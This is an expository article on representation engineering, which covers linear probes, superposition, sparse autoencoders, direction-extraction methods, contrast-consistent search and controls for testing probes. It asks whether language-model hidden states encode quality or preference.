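# Representation engineering and whether the hidden states of language models encode quality or preference

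## Hidden states, directions, and what "quality" and "preference" mean

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing a neural network's internal state while it runs. In a language model, a program that predicts text, this state consists of long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. The lists carry rich information about the model's computations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as opaque to human readers. Researchers therefore search the numbers for patterns that go along with something a person can name, such as the language of a text or whether a statement in it is true. They have also looked for patterns that go along with how good a text is and with whether somebody prefers it. Much of the difficulty in the subject comes from confusing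 these last two properties.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a block of artificial neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

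The layers do not replace the vector. Each one takes the vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. If e is the token's starting vector and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, then the vector after layer l is

h = e + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₗ

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. The vector has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

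A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, and researchers mostly take it from the residual stream. A 200-token reply in a 40-layer model therefore has 8,000 hidden states, and anyone who says the model "encodes" something has to specify which of them encode it.

We have little reason to expect a single entry of a hidden state, such as the 512th, to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the entries without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look at directions rather than individual entries.

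### Concepts as directions

A direction is another vector, w, with as many entries as the hidden state h. Projecting h onto w means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

If w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) has a projection of 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, while (−1, 3, 0.5) has a projection of −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. If w tracks positive sentiment, the text that produced the first state counts as more positive. Changing the second entry of either state would not affect the result, because components at right angles to w add nothing to the projection. A linear probe is a vector w, usually with a constant added, that a researcher has fitted so that the projection predicts some label. Researchers can also use w to change a hidden state. Because w has length one here, adding 3w to a hidden state raises its projection by exactly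 3. Doing this while the model runs, to see how the output changes, is called steering.

This arithmetic is useful only if concepts correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that many of them do. An early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea more exactly. A feature here is any property of the input, such as "this is a question". A representation is linear if features present with strengths x₁ and x₂ appear in the hidden state as x₁a₁ + x₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are fixed directions. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to hidden state has to be linear.

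*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models arrange some features in other shapes. For example, they arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

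One of their examples shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Researchers had trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes to its hidden states. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my stone or my opponent's" reached 99%. The hidden states did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone was on each square. In principle, a search for "quality" could also fail because the probes target the wrong feature.

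A search may succeed in reading a label from hidden states that the later layers never use in that way. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the claim that a label can be read from hidden states with the claim that the model uses it.

### More features than dimensions

A model may represent more features than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Any one text expresses only a few of the possible features, so the small overlaps between directions seldom add up to much noise.

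Researchers call this superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the idea, which predates their work, in tiny networks trained on artificial data, including one that fitted five features into two dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions are needed. Suppose a model has m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text, and a linear probe must recover each feature's strength to within a fixed error. They prove that a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough, and that the number cannot be much smaller. Because m enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A non-linear decoder would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

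Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the packing. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a hidden state as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in a large learned dictionary, and each f says how strongly that entry is active. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for using many entries at once, so most of the f values come out as zero. Nobody supplies labels; a researcher looks afterwards at which texts activate an entry and gives it a name. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and rewrote their activity as anything from 512 to 131,072 features. The training target says nothing about whether the entries are the features that the model itself works with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in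 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, who reviewed 138 studies, treat that as a separate question which good reconstruction does not settle.

In late 2026 several researchers reopened the question of how much superposition there is. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 had looked interpretable, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

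These results are about neurons and mostly don't apply to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, partly because the need for compression is much greater there. That is plausible given the architecture, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and every layer writes to the same stream. So the reason for studying directions in the residual stream holds whether or not MLP neurons show superposition.

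### Where representation engineering came from

The name dates from October 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the approach as an alternative to existing interpretability research. Most of that research tried to explain networks from the bottom up, by working out what single neurons do and how they connect into circuits. Zou and colleagues thought this had worked well for simple mechanisms and badly for complex ones. Finding a circuit took a lot of manual work. Networks were also surprisingly robust when researchers removed entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation purely in terms of circuits.

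Zou and colleagues drew their approach from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between individual cells and another through patterns of activity across populations of cells. They followed the second school and made the whole representation their unit of study. They divided the work into reading, which means locating the representation of a high-level concept, and control, which means changing it. Their baseline method for reading was to show the model texts that vary in the concept, record the hidden states, and fit a linear model to them. The concepts they studied included honesty, emotion, power-seeking and the utility of a described situation.

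Few of the paper's techniques were new. Linear probes were already years old, and other researchers had steered models by adding vectors to their hidden states. The paper's contribution was to group reading and control under one name and apply both to questions of safety. Other researchers adopted the name, and two surveys of the field appeared in February 2025: *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*.

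The distinction that Zou and colleagues drew in 2023 between top-down and bottom-up interpretability has since blurred. SAEs came out of the bottom-up tradition but yield directions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations. Bottom-up research continues in the work on neurons by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap.

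### How human choices enter a model

A model that has only learned to predict text from a large collection will continue a question as readily as answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, a second and much smaller round of training. They usually start with examples of good replies, then use some signal of which replies are better, such as an automatic check that code runs or a person's judgement. The person typically sees two replies to the same prompt and chooses one. Post-training changes the weights that produce the hidden states, so a direction found after post-training may not have existed before it.

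Raters cannot judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a single score, r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

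Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the replies raters chose get high probabilities under this formula. Only differences count, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another reply to the same prompt. The formula also places all replies on a single scale, so it cannot represent raters who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Developers commonly build a reward model by replacing a language model's unembedding step with a single vector w, so that r = w·h, where h is the hidden state at the end of the reply. The reward is then a projection onto a direction, although training has usually changed the layers that produce h as well.

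With a reward model in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. Write π(A) for the probability that the model gives reply A, and π₀(A) for the probability under the starting version. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem makes π(A) proportional to π₀(A) · exp(r(A)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

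P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

Developers can fit this directly to the raters' choices. The resulting model has no score output to inspect, but one can still compute an implied reward from the two sets of probabilities.

### Quality, human preference and model preference

Suppose somebody asks a model whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. One answer reads "No, it is far too narrow." Another gives four confident paragraphs on the wall's length and history and concludes that it is visible. The raters choose the longer answer. When the model can choose between answering this question and doing some other task, it reliably picks the other task.

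Quality means how well a text meets a stated standard. If the standard is factual correctness, the short answer is better, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. The result might change under another standard, such as how much an answer teaches about the wall, so a claim about quality needs a stated standard. Human preference means which reply the raters chose, which here was the long one. That choice describes only these raters on this occasion. They may have been in a hurry, or may have taken length as a sign of care.

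Model preference means which of two options the model reliably chooses. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A choice that flips when the options swap places is not reliable, because it reflects the order of the options more than their content. Text that a model writes on instruction doesn't show its preference either. The model in the example may well write a good answer about the Great Wall if the user gives it no alternative.

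In practice the labels overlap a great deal, which makes them hard to tell apart inside a model. If raters chose the correct answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, a direction that tracks correctness perfectly will predict their choices with 80% accuracy, even if it carries no information about the raters. A direction that is right about correctness in only 90% of pairs will still agree with the raters in at least 70%. Someone who had only the raters' labels could easily report a "human preference direction" from either result. With only correctness labels, they could just as easily mistake a preference direction for a correctness direction. A direction that tracks answer length could also predict both labels.

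A probe can mix correctness with length. If the hidden state contains them as x₁a₁ + x₂a₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of correctness and length and a₁ and a₂ are their directions, a probe w returns x₁(w·a₁) + x₂(w·a₂). Garg and colleagues call the second term interference. The probe measures correctness alone only if w·a₂ is zero, and they show that such a probe can exist even when a₁ and a₂ are not at right angles. But if correct answers in the training data also tend to be long, length helps predict the label. The fitted probe will then often respond partly to length and score long wrong answers too high.

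Only the 200 pairs in which the raters chose the wrong answer can separate the two labels. A direction that tracked only correctness would agree with the raters on 0% of those pairs, but its 80% average over the full set would hide this failure.

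## How a direction is extracted from hidden states

Every method for extracting a direction w starts with a set of texts and one hidden state for each text. Some methods also need a label for each text, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and some need a numerical score. Others need only pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, with no label for which text has more of it.

### Difference in means

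The simplest method takes hidden states from two groups of texts, averages each group, and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

If the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, applied the method to about 100 pairs of chosen and rejected replies. They computed a direction for each layer and token position they considered, then selected one for steering. They also cite a proof by Belrose that no linear method has a lower worst-case error in recovering the direction of a linearly encoded concept.

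Averaging removes only the properties that are equally common in both groups, so if the chosen replies tend to be longer, w will point partly towards length.

### Logistic and ridge regression

Logistic regression takes single replies with a yes-or-no label and fits

P(label is yes) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The fit looks for the w and b that give the true labels the highest probability, minus a penalty λ|w|² that discourages large weights. The output is a direction and a threshold.

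With pairs, the researcher fits a probe with direction w to the difference between two hidden states: P(A better than B) = σ(w·(h_A − h_B)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = w·h, so the probe is in effect a small reward model on top of frozen hidden states. Anything that contributes equally to both states, such as the prompt, cancels out.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, extended the cancellation. They put both texts into one prompt, asked which was better by some criterion, and ran the model twice, once with the answer "1" filled in and once with "2". The two prompts differ in a single token, so subtracting one hidden state from the other removes nearly everything about the texts. The result should still reflect the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", and whether the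 filled-in answer matches the model's judgement. They removed the token difference by centring, which means subtracting the average of all the "1" states from each "1" state, and likewise for "2".

Ridge regression predicts a number y, such as an expert's rating or a utility that someone has fitted to a model's choices. It minimises the average of (y − w·h − b)², plus λ|w|². For centred data the solution is

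w = (C + λI)⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, c lists the covariance of each entry with the score, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters a great deal here because hidden states often have more entries than there are texts. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 entries, some w will fit almost any set of scores perfectly, including random ones.

### The best predictor is not the difference

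These methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first averages one unit higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the second averages the same for both, so the class means differ by δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the covariance matrix is Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The classes are equally large and normally distributed.

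Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0). The class means lie one standard deviation apart along that direction, and a cutoff halfway between them classifies about 69% of answers correctly.

The best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22), about 39 degrees from δ. Up to scale, it computes h₁ − 0.8h₂. The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it correlates with the noise in the first, so subtracting it removes some of that noise. The gap between the classes stays at 1 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, and accuracy rises to about 80%. With enough data and little regularization, logistic regression converges on this direction.

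So the direction that best predicts a label is distinct from the direction along which the classes differ. Steering by adding δ to the average state of incorrect answers produces exactly the average state of correct ones. To raise the classifier's reading by the same amount along the classifier's own direction, we add (0.61, −0.49) instead. This closes only 61% of the gap in the first entry and changes the second entry, where the classes do not differ.

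The classifier also depends on the correlation staying the same. If new data had a correlation of −0.8, the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 62%, while difference in means would still get 69%.

A strong ridge penalty, usually thought of as a guard against overfitting, also turns a regression into something close to a difference in means. In this example the ridge direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). With λ = 0 it is the best classifier. With λ = 1 it lies 22 degrees from the difference in means, δ, and classifies 76% of cases correctly. With λ = 9 it lies under 5 degrees from δ and classifies 70% correctly.

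In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found this pattern in real models. They trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to hidden states while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the one from difference in means scored 0.77, although the two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap may shrink with scale.

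Zou and colleagues compared five ways to extract a direction for the utility of a described situation. The direction from logistic regression predicted the labels best but barely changed the model's output when they intervened with it. Difference in means did best overall.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes difference in means as a "geometry-oriented" method, along with the linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. It classes logistic regression as "statistics-based". This grouping is unhelpful for steering because, as Marks and Tegmark point out, logistic regression converges to the same solution as the support vector machine when the data are perfectly separable.

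### Principal components of pair differences

Zou and colleagues' own reading method can do without labels while it looks for a direction. It has five steps:

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept, such as one ending "The happiness of the scenario is".
2. Record the hidden state at the last token.
3. Pair up the texts, at random if need be, subtract one state from the other, and normalise the difference.
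4. Compute the first principal component of these differences, which is the unit vector v that makes the sum of (v·d)² over all differences d as large as possible.
5. Use labels to decide which end of v means "more".

Step 4 squares the projections because the pairs have no labels showing which text has more of the concept. Half the differences point one way and half the other, so their average would be close to zero, but squaring removes the sign. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. The template also matters, because accuracy on the utility task dropped sharply when Zou and colleagues fed in the scenarios without it.

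The method assumes that the concept accounts for more of the variation between paired texts than anything else does. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs gave much worse results because the few sampled texts happened to differ in some superficial way that the first component captured.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) read the hidden state at the final full stop of statements that a certain city lies in a certain country. The second principal component of the pair differences separated true statements from false ones with 97% accuracy, but the first, which has the highest variance, did so with only 51%.

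### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding what a model represents as true, even when people cannot supply correct labels. The method relies on the idea that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other properties in a model should follow this rule.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a set of yes-no questions and answers each one both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records a hidden state for each version and centres the "Yes" states and the "No" states separately, to remove the difference between the two words. A probe σ(w·h + b) then turns the states into two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

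(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. The useless answer of 0.5 for everything would satisfy this, so the second term penalizes the pair unless one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, the probe averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine which is which, and they reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still includes CCS, for which it uses training labels only to choose between the two readings.

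Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. One model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states did not drop. However, the first principal component of the centred differences reached 70.1% without using the constraint that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

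### Salience instead of truth

The main objection to CCS is that its loss does not single out truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their proof applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. A probe that outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest, has a loss of zero, the best possible, because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find such a probe. Those are empirical questions, and Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on them.

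Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for every unsupervised method they tried, and many contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a more mundane explanation fits equally well, since the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

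Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Both prompts in a pair end in the same random word, so the word should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because models also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "banana", along separate directions. Their method averages the two states of each pair, which should cancel the truth signal and keep the shared distractions, and then clusters these averages. It centres the states within each cluster before training the probe. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with the random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's opinion. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85.

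They also found that the problem was milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's opinion distracted fewer probes, and another of the original experiments did not replicate on any of three models.

Schouten and Bloem rewrote the CCS objective as an eigenvalue problem, which returns a ranked list of directions instead of one. The list helps diagnose problems with CCS more than it fixes them. If a single direction stands out, the pairs probably differ in a single property, whereas several high-scoring directions suggest that they differ in more than one. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS had performed near chance. The top direction in the new ranking separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, and the second picked the right answer 70% of the time. The ranking needs no labels, but someone still had to read the examples to learn what each direction tracked.

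In December 2022, a year before the objection appeared, Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like properties, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many different groups and people, and each set of beliefs follows the same logic as truth. Laurito and colleagues concede that their method does not separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. The accuracy of CCS also still varied between 0.65 and 0.76 with the wording of the instructions.

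The replies therefore make CCS more accurate but don't resolve the central objection that a loss without labels cannot distinguish the property a researcher wants from other consistent properties. The same problem applies to quality and preference, since the most salient difference between two responses could easily be length or formatting. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested CCS on Alpaca, where the label is a human judgement of which response is better, and CCS reached only 53% accuracy. A newer method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, reached 68%.

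### Token, layer, averaging and penalty

Besides choosing a method, the researcher has to select which hidden states to use as the probe's input.

Researchers usually read the hidden state of the last token because only that state can draw on the whole text. To choose a position, Marks and Tegmark swapped single hidden states between a true and a false version of a statement. They found that the states at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation strongly affected the model's true-or-false answer, and they chose to read the state at the punctuation. When they read the last word instead, the top principal components sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

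With Zou and colleagues' templates, the hidden state can be read at the token that names the concept instead of at the last token. On the utility task with a 13-billion-parameter model, reading the last token gave 80.4% accuracy, which fell to 71.7% when the prompt suggested a random answer. Reading the token "happiness" gave 78.6% without the suggestion and 76.9% with it. A misleading suggestion may affect the last token more because the model is about to produce its answer there.

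Middle and later-middle layers often work best. In two of their models, Burns and colleagues got better results from the middle layers than from the last, and Laurito and colleagues used layer 24 of 32 in Mistral-7B. There is no general rule, so researchers try many layers, but reporting the one that scores best on the test can overstate accuracy. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy was 55.5% with the layer that did best on the test and 49.6% with a layer chosen on separate validation examples.

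Averaging hidden states over a whole reply works well for properties that are present throughout, such as tone, because it reduces the noise from individual words. It works poorly for localised properties. If one wrong number in a 200-token reply changes only the hidden state at that number's token, the average moves by only 1/200 of that change. The hidden states of later tokens may also reflect the error, which would make the average move more. Summing instead of averaging would make the result grow with the reply's length, which would build length, a surface feature, into the probe.

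A strong penalty on the weights favours entries with high variance, because a small weight on such an entry already has a large effect. Unless researchers standardise the entries first, the model's arbitrary scales influence the direction.

### Inner products and cosine similarity

Having extracted two directions, researchers often ask whether they are the same, and answer with the cosine similarity:

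cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v||w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The formula assumes that all entries of the hidden state are measured on the same scale, which nothing in the model guarantees. The unembedding step scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state with that token's vector. If we triple the first entry of every hidden state and divide the first entry of every token vector by three, all the scores stay the same. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

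*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that transforming the token vectors by any invertible matrix, and the hidden states by its inverse transpose, leaves the inner products between them unchanged. Rotations also preserve cosines, but most other transformations do not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Researchers who report a cosine assume one of these hypotheses, usually without saying so.

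Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, lie at right angles. They estimate this causal inner product as vᵀM⁻¹w, where v and w are directions in the space of token vectors and M is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits this inner product with bringing probing and steering into a single geometry.

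The two-entry example shows how an inner product can make two directions coincide. If one rescales the hidden states so that the covariance within each class becomes the identity matrix, the difference in means and the best classifier become the same vector. The 39 degrees between them came from measuring angles in the original coordinates. The choice between them still matters, because they have different effects when added to an actual hidden state. Park and colleagues' matrix comes from the vocabulary rather than from a probe's training texts, so their rescaling may differ from this one.

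Unequal variance can mislead even without any change of coordinates. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although they are opposites in the only entry that varies. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), brings the cosine to −1. Unequal variance can also weaken difference in means. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in an entry with a standard deviation of 20, and by 0.5 in an independent entry with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference, (2, 0.5), points mostly along the first entry and classifies about 52% of cases correctly, while the second entry alone would classify over 99% correctly. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation first fixes this case, but not the earlier one with correlated entries.

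When researchers compare a model before and after post-training, a low cosine between the old and new directions for a concept may not mean that the concept has moved. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten hidden states, a description that does not change when the whole space is rescaled, rotated or shifted. They found that when a probe from a base model failed on the fine-tuned version, a simple transformation of part of the space was sometimes partly responsible, so the structure had changed less than other methods indicated.

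### When one line is not enough

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes a direction as a one-dimensional subspace. This suits a property that runs from less to more, but not three unordered categories whose means form an equilateral triangle, because projecting the means onto any line puts one category between the others or merges two of them. Separating k such categories equally can take k − 1 dimensions.

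Quality might need a subspace for a different reason, which is that experts can weigh its components differently. Suppose a model represents correctness and clarity along two directions. Ratings from a panel that weighs them equally will yield a quality direction halfway between the two, and ratings from a panel that cares mostly about correctness will yield one closer to the correctness direction. Neither direction alone represents quality, but both lie in the same plane. A probe trained on one panel's ratings will partly fail on the other's.

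Properties can also combine in ways that a weighted sum can't capture. "Paris is not in Spain" is true because it contains a negation and its core claim is false. No weighted sum of "contains a negation" and "the core claim is true" gives the right verdict for all four combinations. Schouten and Bloem found that Llama 2 handles these cases with three directions, one that separates true statements from false ones, one that tracks the core claim, and one that tracks the negation. The section on truth and honesty discusses such subspaces further.

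Curves are harder to notice, because a linear probe can perform well on them. If texts rated from 1 to 5 had hidden states evenly spaced along a semicircle, a line from the state for 1 to the state for 5 would put all five in the right order, and a regression would look successful. But steering a text from 1 halfway along that line would move its hidden state to the centre of the circle, which is as far from the state for 3 as from the states for 1 and 5. The model may never have produced a hidden state there, and its output could be poor for reasons unrelated to the rating.

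## How a direction is tested

Researchers make three claims about directions. Decodability means that the hidden states predict a label, such as which of two answers is better. Causal influence means that editing the hidden states along the direction changes the model's output. Causal use means that the model relied on the information along the direction when it made its decision. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish these claims in a study of language models that judge other models' answers. They test decodability with probes and causal influence with interventions on the running model, but leave causal use as an open question.

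Decodability and causal influence can each occur without the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes experiments on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the states at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

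### Controls for decodability

A probe can fit even random labels, so only its accuracy on texts outside its training set is useful evidence, and that accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline.

One comparison is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. With two equally common labels, accuracy should come out near 50%. If it comes out at 58%, perhaps because the researcher picked the best of 40 layers on a small test set, an accuracy of 60% with the real labels is not impressive. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a significance test. If none of 999 shuffled runs reaches the accuracy found with the real labels, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also suggests running the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on some information about which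 words a text contains, so the probe may do fairly well. Only the accuracy above that level reflects what the model learned in training.

Shuffling breaks every link between texts and labels, including the correlation between length and label, so a probe that uses only length would easily pass this control.

Two replies to the same prompt have a lot in common, so both should go on the same side of the split between training and test texts. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) kept all eight queries from each scenario together and reserved five whole domains for testing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) left out one topic at a time and tested on that topic. Testing on unseen domains or topics guards against a probe that has only learned that, say, the coding answers in a dataset are mostly good and the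 poems mostly bad.

To remove surface features, a researcher lists them for each text as a vector s, fits a regression h ≈ a + Bs to the hidden states h of the training texts, and gives the probe only the remainder, h − a − Bs. On those texts, no linear function of the remainder correlates with any feature in s. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed nine features this way on a benchmark where the better answer is usually the shorter one. Average probe accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

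The result after such a correction can still be too high, because the regression removes only the linear effects of the features that somebody measured. It can also be too low. If good answers really are shorter because they leave out padding, removing length also removes part of the quality. A simpler alternative is to balance the data. For example, if raters chose the longer reply in 700 of 1,000 pairs, keeping a random 300 of those 700 and all 300 of the others leaves a set in which raters preferred the longer reply exactly half the time.

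Another baseline fits the same kind of probe to vectors from a separate text encoder, a different model that turns text into vectors. Choo and colleagues predicted whether a user's request requires outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. A prediction counted only if all three yes-or-no labels were right, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Probes on the hidden states of four models reached 92 to 95%. Classifiers based on word counts, short character and word sequences, or a sentence encoder reached 83 to 86%, so most of the accuracy could be reached without the models' hidden states. The gap was wider on 220 queries with misleading wording, where the probes reached 58 to 62% and the baselines 36 to 39%. One such query asks about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number asked for.

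Any information the hidden states contain about a text is also in the text itself, so a good enough encoder could in principle match any probe. The comparison measures how easily a linear probe can extract that information. The result also depends on the encoder, and Choo and colleagues used one much smaller than the models they probed. Gilg and colleagues used an encoder with 8 billion parameters as a baseline for probes that predict which tasks a model chooses.

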